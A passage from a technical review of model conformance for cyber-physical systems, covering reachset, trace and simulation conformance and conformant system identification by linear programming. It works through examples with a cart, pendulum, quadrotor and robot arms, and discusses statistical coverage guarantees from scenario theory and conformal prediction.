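A model can match the pendulum's outputs without matching its states. If the model allows enough noise on each angle reading, it can reproduce any recorded sequence of angles, regardless of its velocity. It is then trace-conformant, but a proof that its velocity stays below a limit doesn't carry over to the real pendulum. Simulation conformance prevents this by comparing the velocities too. It can also reveal a missing disturbance. Without $w_k$, a pendulum at 0.10 rad moving at 0.2 rad/s must be at exactly 0.11 rad after 0.05 s. A recorded angle of 0.111 rad contradicts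 the model, and adding uncertainty about the torque can't fix it, because torque doesn't affect the angle until a step later.

Simulation conformance is simpler to check in that comparing single steps is enough, because the state holds everything about the past that affects the future. If the model can match every possible next state and output of the real system from every state and input, it can match whole runs by linking the steps together. This assumes that the model may draw a new disturbance at each step, whereas an unknown constant would have to keep the same value throughout the run. The induction behind provably safe reinforcement learning relies on the same one-step containment of states.

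| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over | What engineers must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Each possible output at each step | Avoidance of unsafe outputs at each step; reachset temporal logic | Outputs |
| Trace | Each whole output sequence | The above, and temporal properties of outputs | Outputs over a whole run |
| Simulation | Each joint sequence of states and outputs | The above, and properties of internal states | All states and outputs |

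Reachset temporal logic covers statements about all possible outputs at given times, for example that every possible position at step 10 lies inside a parking bay. It can't express that every run enters the bay at some time, where that time may differ between runs.

Reachset conformance demands less of the measurements than trace conformance because it checks each time step separately. The outputs at steps 3 and 7 could come from different runs of the same test case, whereas trace conformance needs a recording of a single run. Simulation conformance needs every state variable, which Roehm, Rausch and Althoff consider unavailable for most real systems. It is more practical when the target system is a detailed simulator, because engineers can read out its states. If the sensors are noisy, conformance established from their readings applies to the measured quantities, not the true ones. A proof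 that the measured gap stays above 1 m must therefore allow for sensor error before it can rule out a collision.

### From software tests to vehicle models

Hartung and colleagues date formal conformance testing to work by Jan Tretmans in the early 1990s. He treated programs as systems that jump between discrete states, and required that, for every possible input, a program produce only outputs that its specification allows. Dang and van Osch later extended the idea to *hybrid systems*, which combine such jumps with continuous motion. Trace conformance is essentially the same relation that other researchers call language inclusion, refinement or behavioural inclusion.

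In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*, Althoff and Dolan (2012) wanted to verify a car's planned manoeuvres while it drives, which requires a simple model. They used a "bicycle model" with six state variables, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. They compared it with a 28-variable model of a BMW 320i that includes suspension, the spin of each wheel and nonlinear tyres. To make up for the simplifications, they enlarged the bicycle model's set of starting states and added disturbance.

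The reachable set of the 28-variable model was too hard to compute, so Althoff and Dolan searched for a state outside the bicycle model's reachable set by running simulations that branched out towards unexplored states. They did this for an evasive manoeuvre, a bend and the moose test (a sudden swerve around an obstacle). Their result extends to a real BMW only if the 28-variable model contains the real car's behaviour.

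The 2016 paper by Roehm and colleagues turned this practice into the formal definition of reachset conformance and tested it on the same pair of car models. It argued that when only safety matters, trace conformance, the stricter relation, excludes usable models without any benefit, and that the models satisfying it tend to become bloated. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares the competing conformance relations and gives guidance on choosing one. The 2022 paper by Roehm, Rausch and Althoff applied reachset conformance to measurements from a real automated vehicle, which it describes as the first such application.

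### Closeness in time and value

Some researchers measure how far apart two systems are instead of requiring one system's traces to include the other's. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, consider cases such as a controller model and the code generated from it for a small processor. The code rounds numbers and acts slightly late. If each version produces one trace per test case, neither includes the other's trace, though the difference may be harmless.

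Leaving aside the bookkeeping for discrete jumps, two traces $y$ and $y'$ are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if for every time $t$ there is a time $s$ with

$$|t - s| \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \|y(t) - y'(s)\| \le \varepsilon,$$

and the same holds with the two traces exchanged. Each value of one trace must therefore appear in the other, to within $\varepsilon$, at most $\tau$ earlier or later. Here $\tau$ is a tolerance in time, not the torque of the pendulum example.

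When two systems are close, a property of one holds for the other in a weaker form. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos give rules that rewrite a metric temporal logic formula true of the original model into a weaker one true of the derived model. Suppose a modelled robot always stays at least 2 m from a wall and stops within 3 s. If the real robot conforms to the model within tolerances of 0.2 s in time, 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, it stays at least 1.5 m away and slows to 0.5 m/s or less within 3.2 s. To guarantee 2 m of real clearance, an engineer therefore has to prove 2.5 m on the model.

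If $\tau = 0$, closeness to a nominal model is a form of containment, because the target system's trace stays within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction exactly when it is a trace of the nominal model with an output error of up to $\varepsilon$ added. Proving an extra half metre of clearance then has the same effect as adding half a metre of uncertainty to a safety model.

But a single tolerance has to cover the whole run. The possible positions of the car on the wet road span 2.2 m after one second and 18 m once it has stopped. Any nominal prediction of the stopping position is at least 9 m from one of the possible positions, so the tolerance must be at least 9 m from the start of the run. The reachable set of a safety model, by contrast, starts narrow and widens as the errors build up.

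The time tolerance is most useful for signals that jump. If a valve opens 5 ms late, the modelled and real valve positions briefly differ by the full distance between closed and open, so a small tolerance in value can't cover the delay. A safety model can cover it by allowing either position during those 5 ms. Time tolerance helps less with the braking car. A brake delay of 0.15 s shifts the car's speed curve in time, but it also leaves the car permanently 3 m further down the road.

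Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that conformance should be a measure of distance. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a distance can rank two imperfect models and direct testing towards inputs where they differ most. It is also useful for comparing successive versions during development. For a safety proof, containment is better because a property proved for the model holds unchanged for the real system. Containment is also preserved along a chain of models, whereas tolerances add up: if the code is within 0.5 m of the model and the machine within 0.5 m of the code, the machine may be 1 m from the model.

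The definition of closeness also matches each moment separately, so two signals can count as close even if they run through the same values in a slightly different order. Stricter variants, including one based on the Skorokhod distance, rule this out.

### Checking a claim about every test case

Each of the three containment relations covers all the test cases, usually infinitely many, under which the target system can operate. A claim of conformance applies only to that operating range. A car model that omits air drag, for example, may conform at speeds up to 20 m/s but fail at 30 m/s. Even within the range, a finite number of measurements can refute conformance but can't prove it. Rausch and Oehlerking distinguish *conformance checking*, which compares a model with given recordings, from *conformance testing*, which has to produce enough recordings to argue that the model conforms. They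 note that engineers usually lack a clear definition of "enough".

Measurements also miss what happens between samples. *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) shows that the soundness of a verdict from closeness-based tests depends on the system's dynamics and the sampling rate. A car at 20 m/s, measured every 0.1 s, can be 1 m away from its nearest recorded position. A relation that covers only the sampled moments needs a margin for this distance before it can rule out a collision between samples.

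Engineers can rarely compute a model's exact reachable set, so to refute a model, Roehm and colleagues compare measurements with an over-approximation of that set. They allow for a measurement error of up to $\varepsilon$ and count a measurement as a counterexample only if every point within $\varepsilon$ of it lies outside the over-approximation. This guarantees that the true output is outside the exact reachable set. With a looser over-approximation, the test misses more failures. Althoff and Dolan had drawn a box around the reachable set, which leaves empty corners when the set is slanted. Roehm and colleagues used tighter enclosures and could refute more versions of the bicycle model.

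Over-approximating the reachable set is dangerous when checking conformance, because it can lead an engineer to accept a model that lacks some of the real system's behaviour. Suppose the exact reachable set of the braking car after two seconds runs from 24 to 31.4 m, and a coarse algorithm computes 22 to 33 m. A real car is measured at 32 m, which lies inside the computed set, so the engineer accepts the model. Later, a better algorithm computes 23.9 to 31.5 m for the same model, and the engineer certifies that the car can't have reached an obstacle at 31.8 m by then. The real car can hit it. Both algorithms work correctly, but the model was never conformant, and the coarse algorithm's set contained the measurement only because it was larger than the exact set.

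*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) requires that the safety proof use the same algorithm that established conformance, or one that over-approximates more. Adjusting an algorithm's settings to compute tighter sets and remove false alarms is free of risk only if conformance doesn't depend on the looser sets.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff avoid this restriction by comparing the measurements with a subset of the model's exact reachable set. The model can produce any measurement in this subset, so the proof can use any algorithm that over-approximates the reachable set.

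## How is a conformant model built from measurements?

Engineers make a nominal model conformant by adding uncertainty until the model can reproduce every recorded measurement. A large enough uncertainty set achieves this for almost any model, but *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) points out that the result can be too conservative to prove properties that the real system has. Engineers therefore look for the smallest uncertainty set that still makes every measurement reachable.

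Ordinary system identification fits a model's parameters to data by minimising an average prediction error, without limiting the largest error. In set-membership identification, an older method, the engineer fixes an error bound in advance and computes all parameter values that agree with the data within it. Lützow and Althoff note that this bound is hard to choose, since a generous one admits too many models and a tight one may admit none. Conformant identification instead determines the bound from the data.

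The engineer first chooses a nominal model, which can come from physics or from ordinary identification, and decides where uncertainty may enter, for instance through the starting state, the motor torque, an outside disturbance or the sensor readings. An optimisation then computes how large each uncertainty has to be.

### Three measurements of a cart

Suppose a cart on a rail moves forward by about 1 m per step. Its model is

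$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 1 + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le \alpha.$$

The cart starts at 0, and its exactly measured positions after one, two and three steps are 1.1, 1.9 and 3.4 m. The nominal model predicts 1, 2 and 3 m, so the errors (measured minus predicted) are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4 m.

Reachset conformance only requires each measurement to lie in the reachable set of its own step. After $k$ steps, $k$ disturbances may have added up, so the reachable set is $[k - k\alpha,\; k + k\alpha]$. The three measurements require $\alpha \ge 0.1$, $\alpha \ge 0.1/2$ and $\alpha \ge 0.4/3$. The smallest bound that satisfies all three is $\alpha \approx 0.133$.

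Trace conformance requires a single sequence of disturbances to produce all three measurements. That sequence is $w_0 = 0.1$, $w_1 = 1.9 - 1.1 - 1 = -0.2$ and $w_2 = 3.4 - 1.9 - 1 = 0.5$, which requires $\alpha = 0.5$. The model with $\alpha = 0.133$ can also reach 3.4 m, but only with a disturbance of 0.133 m in every step, which takes it through 1.133 and 2.267 m instead of the measured 1.1 and 1.9 m.

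Suppose a controller uses the smaller model and starts a new prediction from each measurement. At 1.9 m, it predicts that the next position will lie in [2.767, 3.033] m, but the cart moves to 3.4 m. If there were a wall at 3.2 m, the safety check would pass and the cart would hit the wall, even though the engineer fitted the model to a recording of this same movement.

The fit used only a test case that started at 0. A controller that re-verifies from each new measurement needs a model fitted to test cases that start from those measurements. CORA, the reachability software that Althoff describes, has a function that creates such test cases by cutting one long recording into short, overlapping pieces, each starting one step after the previous one. For the cart, the test cases starting at 0, 1.1 and 1.9 m require $\alpha = 0.5$. Each short test case also needs its own starting state, which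 engineers usually have to estimate because sensors rarely measure every state variable.

### Zonotopes

A model with several variables needs an uncertainty set with several dimensions. Many identification methods use *zonotopes*, which have the form

$$\langle c, G \rangle = \{\, c + G\lambda \;:\; \lambda \in [-1, 1]^{\nu} \,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre, and the $\nu$ columns of the matrix $G$ are the *generators*. The zonotope consists of all points one can reach from the centre by adding every generator, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) turns it into a hexagon.

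Zonotopes suit reachability analysis because the two operations a linear model needs are simple and exact. Multiplying a zonotope $\langle c, G \rangle$ by a matrix $A$ gives $\langle Ac, AG \rangle$. Adding a disturbance set to a state set means adding their centres and combining their generators into one list. The reachable sets of a discrete-time linear model are therefore also zonotopes, which avoids the wrapping effect, but the number of generators grows with each step.

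To identify the uncertainty set, the engineer chooses the directions of the generators and finds their lengths by optimisation. The set becomes $\langle 0, G\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) \rangle$, where each entry of $\alpha$ scales one generator. For the pendulum of the previous section, $\alpha$ can have five entries, which bound the starting angle error, the starting velocity error, the torque error, the disturbance of the angle and the sensor noise.

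Some methods also let the centre of the disturbance set move. If the cart's disturbance may lie anywhere between $c - \alpha$ and $c + \alpha$, reachset conformance needs only $\alpha \approx 0.092$, with $c \approx 0.042$. Shifting the centre has the same effect as correcting the nominal step from 1 m to 1.042 m.

### The linear program

A linear program minimises a linear objective under linear constraints, and standard solvers find its best solution even with many thousands of variables. In conformant identification, membership in the scaled zonotope involves products $\alpha_i \lambda_i$ of two unknowns, which are nonlinear. Replacing each product with a new variable $\beta_i = \alpha_i \lambda_i$ removes this nonlinearity, since the condition $|\lambda_i| \le 1$ becomes $|\beta_i| \le \alpha_i$.

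Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use this substitution in a method called ConfID, which fits models for all three conformance relations with one form of linear program:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; \gamma\,\alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \ge 0, \quad |\beta^{(m)}| \le H\alpha, \quad d^{(m)} = M^{(m)}\beta^{(m)} \;\text{ for every test case } m.$$

The vector $d^{(m)}$ holds the differences between the measurements of test case $m$ and the nominal predictions. The variables $\beta^{(m)}$ are the errors, disturbances and noise values that account for these differences, and the known matrix $M^{(m)}$ describes how each affects the outputs. The matrix $H$ applies the same bounds $\alpha$ at every time step.

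The relations differ in which measurements share the same $\beta$. In the trace program for the cart, one sequence has to account for everything:

$$0.1 = \beta_0, \qquad -0.1 = \beta_0 + \beta_1, \qquad 0.4 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 + \beta_2.$$

The reachset program gives each measurement its own sequence, so it has six auxiliary variables instead of three. For a drone model with six state variables and ten uncertain inputs, a 20-step test case needs 2,220 auxiliary variables for reachset conformance but only 206 for trace conformance, which is the stricter relation. For simulation conformance, ConfID cuts the recordings into single steps, each starting from a measured state.

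The cost $\gamma\alpha$ measures the total size of the reachable sets. The *interval norm* is a simple measure of a set's size, equal to the sum of the half-widths of the smallest upright box around the set. For the cart it is $(1 + 2 + 3)\alpha = 6\alpha$, so $\gamma = 6$. The interval norm exaggerates the size of a thin, slanted set. For example, the generator (1, 1) has interval norm 2, but only 1.41 after a 45° rotation. ConfID therefore adds up the norm over several random rotations.

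Minimising this cost doesn't necessarily attribute errors to their true source. Suppose the cart's model also allows sensor noise of up to $\rho$. Noise adds $\rho$ to the half-width of each reachable set, whereas disturbances accumulate over the steps, so the cost becomes $6\alpha + 3\rho$. The trace-conformant model that minimises it has $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\rho = 0.22$. Its reachable set after three steps has a half-width of 0.4 m, compared with 1.5 m for the model without noise.

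If the sensor is that noisy, the second model is much better. But the measurements in the example were exact, so the cart jumped forward by 1.5 m in the last step, while the fitted model allows at most 1.06 m. A controller that starts from the 1.9 m reading and treats it as exact predicts a true position of at most 2.96 m. If it allows for a reading error of 0.22 m in the starting position, it predicts a next reading between 2.40 and 3.40 m, which just includes the measured 3.4 m. But it still predicts a true position of at most 3.18 m, short of the wall at 3.2 m. By allowing for sensor noise, the engineer makes an assumption about the sensor that these three position measurements can't test.

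### When the program has no solution

Sometimes no uncertainty set of the chosen form, however large, can account for the data. For example, the earlier pendulum model left out the angle disturbance, so a single recorded angle that contradicts the model makes the simulation program infeasible.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show that the program has a solution for every possible data set if and only if the rows of $M$ are linearly independent, so that the available uncertainties can move the outputs in every direction. If the program is infeasible, the engineer can therefore add a generator or choose less restrictive equations.

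A feasible program is weaker evidence, because noise on every output can compensate for any modeling error. For example, a bad model in which the cart stands still apart from disturbances becomes reachset-conformant with $\alpha \approx 1.133$. The only sign of the error is that this bound is more than eight times the better model's 0.133.

Replacing the nominal model is harder than scaling its uncertainties. Lützow and Althoff distinguish white-box identification, where the equations are known, from gray-box identification, where some parameters are unknown, and black-box identification, where the equations themselves come from data. When parameters or equations are unknown, the optimisation is no longer linear, and no method is guaranteed to find the best model in finite time. Lützow and Althoff therefore accept a good local solution, which may be more conservative than necessary but is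 still constrained to contain the measurements.

### Nonlinear models

The outputs of a nonlinear model are not linear in $\beta$, so ConfID replaces the model with a linear approximation around the predicted trajectory of each test case. The linear program ensures that the reachable sets of this approximation contain every measurement, but the nonlinear model may still be unable to reach some of the measurements.

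In the earlier air drag example, adding up to 0.026 m/s² of extra drag let the tangent line cover the true curve between 10 and 30 m/s. ConfID closes the gap by adding the negated error to the nonlinear model instead. If the nonlinear model is allowed an extra acceleration between 0 and 0.026 m/s², it can cancel the difference between the two models at any of these speeds and reproduce everything the linear model does. It can then reach every measurement that the program placed in the linear model's sets.

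The engineer can also use the linear approximation for the safety proof, which makes the compensation unnecessary. If the proof uses the nonlinear model instead, standard reachability algorithms enclose the linearisation error a second time, so the sets in the proof are larger than necessary.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested the compensation on a simulated drone. They scaled its disturbances, noise and command errors by factors from 0.25 to 4 and fitted models to 100 test cases in each of 20 repetitions. With compensation, the models reproduced every test case used for fitting. Without compensation, simulation-conformant models covered about 90% of cases at the smallest scale and 70% at the largest, while reachset- and trace-conformant models still reproduced about 95% of the cases used for fitting, because the uncertainties over a whole run can account for most of the linearisation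 error. Compensation made the sets 7% larger at the smallest scale and 30% larger at the largest.

### Comparing models fitted for each relation

The main ConfID experiments, in a paper still under review, used three systems. The first was a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the one in its model. The second was a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with 5% more mass and rotational inertia than its model. The third was a real KUKA KR300 R2500, an industrial robot with six joints. For each system, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff drew 200 test cases, fitted the models, and checked them on 100 unseen test cases. They repeated this 50 times.

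The table gives average coverage, which here means the share of unseen test cases the model could reproduce under each relation. Set sizes are per output dimension and relative to those of the reachset-conformant model.

| Model fitted for | Pendulum: reachset | Pendulum: trace | Pendulum: simulation | Quadrotor: trace | Quadrotor: simulation | Quadrotor: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
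| Trace | 99% | 98% | 5% | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

On the quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen traces, even though their sets were almost as large as those of the trace-conformant models. This weakens the 2016 argument by Roehm and colleagues that trace-conformant models tend to become bloated. Their concern still applies where a model has no suitable place for noise, as when the cart needed $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.133.

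Simulation conformance required larger sets than trace conformance. A factor of 1.67 per dimension makes the quadrotor's set of possible positions about 2.8 times as large in area. But a safety function that predicts from each measured state as if it were exact needs simulation conformance, which the trace-conformant models almost never provided.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also compared ConfID with a simpler method, the *residual box*, which encloses the nominal model's prediction errors in a box and rescales the box using held-back test cases. On the quadrotor, the residual box for traces covered 91% of unseen cases with sets 30% larger than those of the reachset-conformant model, whereas ConfID covered 97% with sets 1% larger. On the KUKA data, its trace sets were about 10% larger. A version of ConfID that also held back data for rescaling had sets of the same size as the original,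 but its coverage varied more. On the quadrotor, ConfID's reachset-conformant models reached at least 90% coverage in all 50 repetitions, while the version with held-back data fell short in up to 12 and the residual box in up to 16.

The two simulated systems were favourable cases because their models had the right equations and only a few wrong constants. The KUKA data are a harder test. Theory predicts an average coverage of 97% for reachset and trace conformance and 94% for simulation conformance, and all the methods came within about one percentage point of these values. The signals had passed through a low-pass filter, so these results apply to the filtered joint angles and velocities. A controller that uses raw signals would need a new fit.

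Most fits took seconds on an Apple M5 Pro. With 200 test cases of 20 steps, the quadrotor's trace program took about 5 s and its simulation program about 1 s. The reachset program, which has many more auxiliary variables, averaged 98 s, and its time varied widely between repetitions. On the KUKA data, no program took more than about 11 s.

### Steep friction

Friction caused the most serious difficulty with the KUKA robot. The model describes part of the friction in each joint with the function $\tanh(20v)$, where $v$ is the joint's velocity in rad/s. This function rises from −0.96 at −0.1 rad/s to 0.96 at 0.1 rad/s, so a straight line approximates it badly near standstill. ConfID bounds the linearisation error using the function's second derivative, which reaches about 308 in this range.

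Bounding the linearisation error can greatly overstate the uncertainty, as a made-up example of a single joint shows. Suppose friction changes the joint's velocity at a rate of $-\tanh(20v)$ rad/s², each step lasts 0.1 s, and the engineer linearises at standstill. If the velocity is uncertain by $\delta$, the error bound adds about $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 308 \cdot 0.1 \cdot \delta^2 = 15.4\,\delta^2$ to the uncertainty in the next step. Starting from 0.03 rad/s, the uncertainty grows to 0.044, 0.073, 0.157, 0.53 and 4.9 rad/s within five steps, although friction of this strength could never change the velocity by more than 0.1 rad/s in one step. The growth comes from the bounding method, which computes each error bound from a set that the previous bound has already widened.

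In the KUKA experiments, this divergence affected every simulation-conformant model whenever it predicted several steps ahead. The fit still worked because it used single steps from measured states. For the reachset- and trace-conformant models, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff left out torque uncertainty to avoid the problem, but the bounds still diverged in one of the 50 repetitions, and they excluded that repetition from the averages. For multi-step checks on the simulation-conformant models, they could report coverage only for the linear approximation. Without a tighter error bound, the simulation-conformant robot model is therefore of little use for planning several steps ahead.

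### Robot arms and a vehicle

*Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (Liu and Althoff, 2018) was the first paper to demonstrate reachset-conformant identification on a real robot. Althoff's CORA paper reports data from a Schunk LWA 4P, a six-joint arm, consisting of 152 sequences of motor torques of up to five seconds each. The robot performed every sequence 15 times from the same starting state. Repeating the sequences helps separate randomness from ignorance, because differences between the 15 runs show scatter, while an error common to all of them suggests that the nominal model is inaccurate.

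The fit required starting positions uncertain by at most 0.0075 rad, or 0.43°, in any joint. The torque disturbance ranged from −1.0 to 1.0 Nm in the sixth joint and from −6.9 to 2.6 Nm in the third. The lopsided interval for the third joint suggests a systematic error in the nominal model. For the first joint, the fit also returned a starting velocity of up to 1.2 rad/s, about 70° per second, which is hard to believe for an arm that always starts from the same state. More likely, the fit attributed some other error to this variable. The model still contains the recorded outputs, but the interval shouldn't be read as a measurement of the joint's speed.

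Liu, Schürmann and Althoff linked identification to controller design in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021, published in a journal in 2023). Their linear program expresses containment through *halfspaces*, the flat boundaries of a zonotope, so it doesn't need the auxiliary variables $\beta$. This approach is efficient when there are few outputs. A zonotope with 50 generators has at most 100 boundaries in two dimensions but can have more than four million in six.

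Roehm, Rausch and Althoff used a different search for their automated vehicle. They recorded driving data and treated the bounds on the model's uncertainties as parameters to tune. For each setting of the bounds, they computed the reachable sets and how far each measurement lay from their boundaries. They chose the next setting by Bayesian optimisation, which relies on a statistical estimate built from the settings tried so far. This method needs no special knowledge of the model's internal structure and works for hybrid systems. Unlike a linear program, it can't guarantee the smallest possible bounds. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff report that the resulting model contained the recorded driving and was still precise enough for verification.

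### Robots that touch things

Contact is difficult to model because the equations change when a robot touches a surface. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) uses a model with two modes, one for free motion and one for contact, in which the surface acts like a spring with a damper. The model includes uncertainty in the motion in each mode, the measured outputs and the switch between modes.

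To fit the model, Tang and Althoff split each recording at the points where the nominal model switches modes. For given model parameters, such as surface stiffness, a linear program finds the smallest uncertainty sets for each mode. An outer search then adjusts the parameters to shrink these sets further.

In a test of the method, two robots with three joints each struck a wooden board at seven vertical speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s. Each robot made five runs per speed, and each run gave 2,000 measurements over two seconds. A model fitted to ten runs of the first robot, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s, contained every measurement at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, which were not used in the fitting.

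The same model did not contain all the measurements at 0.25 m/s. At that speed the impact tilted the robot's mounting, which hadn't happened to this extent in the runs used for fitting. Adding a single run at 0.25 m/s to the fitting data gave a model that contained all the runs at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s, but the bound on the force error during contact grew from about 154 N to 240 N in each direction. The new model therefore allows a range of forces at least 480 N wide at any moment of contact, which makes it hard to prove that the force stays below a limit such as Tang and Althoff's example of 300 N.

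The engineer can influence these bounds by changing the weights in the cost function. When Tang and Althoff doubled the weight on force for the original ten runs, the bound on the force error fell from 154 N to 89 N, but the position sets became wider. Since both models contain all the measurements, an engineer can check forces with the reweighted model and positions with the original one.

In these models, the program assigned almost none of the variation during contact to random disturbances of the motion, and most of the force variation to output error. An error of 154 N is probably far larger than that of the actual force sensor, so this looks like the same effect as in the cart example, where treating a real jump as noise increased the program's objective the least.

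Fitting the uncertainty sets to the ten runs took 229 s with halfspaces and 806 s with auxiliary variables. The outer search can need hundreds of such fits, so Tang and Althoff used fewer measurements per run while adjusting the parameters and the full recordings for the final fit.

Tang and Althoff also added one run of the second robot, at 0.2 m/s, to the first robot's ten. The new model's reachable set contained the measurements of both robots at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, except that at 0.1 m/s some positions of the second robot lay outside it by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 s. Even this small miss means that the model isn't reachset conformant for the second robot. They suggest adding more test cases or enlarging the set by hand.

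## What can finite data guarantee about unseen behaviour?

Tang and Althoff found that a model that contains every recording of one robot can still miss measurements of another. No finite number of recordings rules this out. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, ask whether an uncertain model could have produced the observed data with disturbances and modelling errors inside its stated bounds. If it couldn't, the data refute the model, but even if it could, the next experiment may still refute it. The same holds for conformance, so a guarantee about unseen behaviour needs an assumption that the data can't supply.

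### Assumptions about the system

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that prove properties of a system from recorded data. Some assume random sampling. Others assume a structural property such as monotonicity, or Lipschitz continuity, which means that a quantity can't change faster than a certain rate.

Suppose the acceleration error of the car model without air drag depends only on speed and changes by at most 0.021 m/s² for every 1 m/s. Engineers measure the error exactly at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 40 m/s. Every speed in this range is within 1 m/s of a measured one, so the error there differs from a measured value by at most 0.021 m/s². These 21 measurements therefore guarantee a bound on the error at every speed from 0 to 40 m/s. But if the error depended on six variables, a grid with 21 values of each would need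 about 86 million measurements.

The assumed rate is itself a claim about unseen behaviour, and a tyre that suddenly loses grip would violate it. Estimating the rate from the same measurements doesn't solve the problem, because a jump up and back down between two measured speeds wouldn't appear in the data.

Monotonicity can further reduce the number of tests needed. If the longest possible stopping distance never falls as speed rises, a bound for 20 m/s also covers every lower speed. A known noise bound also provides guarantees. If a scale is never off by more than 5 kg and reads 1,500 kg, the car's mass is guaranteed to be between 1,495 and 1,505 kg. All these guarantees depend on their assumptions being true.

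### Sampling at random

A statistical guarantee does not need such knowledge of the system, but it assumes that the engineer draws the test cases independently from the distribution of cases that will occur in use. *Coverage* is then the probability that the fitted model contains the measured trace of a new test case.

The cart model of the previous section had a single fitted bound $\alpha$. Each test case requires some minimum value of $\alpha$, and the fit takes the largest of these values. A new test case lies outside the model only if it requires a larger value than all $n$ earlier ones. Since the $n+1$ cases come in random order, the chance that the last one requires the largest value is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1% when $n = 99$.

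The argument also works for $d$ fitted scaling factors. A *support* test case is one whose removal would change the fit. There are at most $d$ of them, because the solution of a linear program with $d$ unknowns is a corner that $d$ constraints are enough to fix. If the model doesn't contain a new test case, adding that case to the data would change the fit, so it is a support case of the enlarged data set. At most $d$ of the $n+1$ cases are support cases, and each case is equally likely to be the new one. The expected coverage $\eta$ therefore satisfies

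$$\mathbb{E}[\eta] \ge 1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

This is an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky data set can give a worse model. Scenario theory, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in the mid-2000s for optimisation with random constraints, also limits the bad luck:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\eta \ge 1-\epsilon\} \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

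Here $\epsilon$ is the share of new test cases that the engineer allows to fall outside the model, and the right-hand side is the *confidence* that the data set was good enough to meet this limit. Both bounds hold for any distribution. They give one answer to how many recordings are "enough", a question that Rausch and Oehlerking found engineers usually leave open.

### Why only the scaling factors count

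The linear program from the previous section has many more unknowns than scaling factors. For the quadrotor with 10-step test cases, the trace program has 16 scaling factors and 106 auxiliary variables per test case, or 21,200 auxiliary variables for 200 test cases. If $d$ had to count all these variables, the bounds would be useless, and extra data wouldn't help because each new test case adds another 106 variables.

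Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove that the auxiliary variables can be eliminated from the optimisation. For each test case, they take the set of scaling factors with which the model can reproduce the measurements for at least one choice of that case's auxiliary variables. This set is convex and does not depend on the other test cases. Minimising the cost over the scaling factors that lie in all these sets gives the same model as the full program. The auxiliary variables are only used to reproduce the existing recordings, and a new test case has its own.

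### The pendulum in numbers

The pendulum model has five scaling factors for reachset and trace conformance. With 500 traces, the first bound gives expected coverage of at least 99%. The second gives coverage of at least 95% with confidence above $1-10^{-6}$. Raising this coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces.

Most experiments can't collect enough data to guarantee much smaller failure rates. Guaranteeing an expected failure rate of one in a million takes about five million traces. Each trace in the pendulum experiments lasted half a second, so recording five million would take 29 days, not counting the time to reset the pendulum. The engineer would need about 23 million traces to guarantee the same rate with a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$.

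Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested the bounds on the simulated pendulum. They drew 200 data sets for each combination of four sizes and three conformance relations, 2,400 in all, and checked each fitted model on 1,000 unseen test cases. Coverage fell below the value guaranteed at 99% confidence for 5 of the 2,400 models, while the theory permits up to 24. The bounds were cautious because the fits for reachset and trace conformance had 2.2 to 2.7 support cases on average, fewer than the five the bounds assume. Some scaling factors were zero, and the one for the starting velocity was zero in every draw.

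An engineer can't simply recompute the bound with a smaller $d$ after seeing this, because the data would then have influenced the choice of $d$. A variant of scenario theory called wait-and-judge lets the engineer count the support cases afterwards, with a correction.

A small $d$ chosen in advance gives a better guarantee but a less flexible uncertainty set. The standard set for the KUKA robot would have had at least 24 scaling factors, and with 200 test cases the guaranteed expected coverage would have been only 88%. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore tied several uncertainties together in fixed proportions, which left seven factors for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance.

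### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives similar guarantees for any predictor, including a neural network. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, fits the predictor on part of the data and holds back the rest. It computes the prediction errors on the held-back part, picks one of the largest as a threshold, and predicts that new errors will stay below it. With 19 held-back points, using the largest error as the threshold gives 95% coverage on average.

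The true coverage can vary widely around its average. With 19 held-back points, there is a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that it is below 90%. With 999 points and the 950th smallest error as the threshold, the average is still 95%, but that chance is below one in a million. The guarantee on average coverage requires only *exchangeable* data, meaning that every order of the data points is equally likely, but calculating the chance of low coverage requires independent draws from one distribution.

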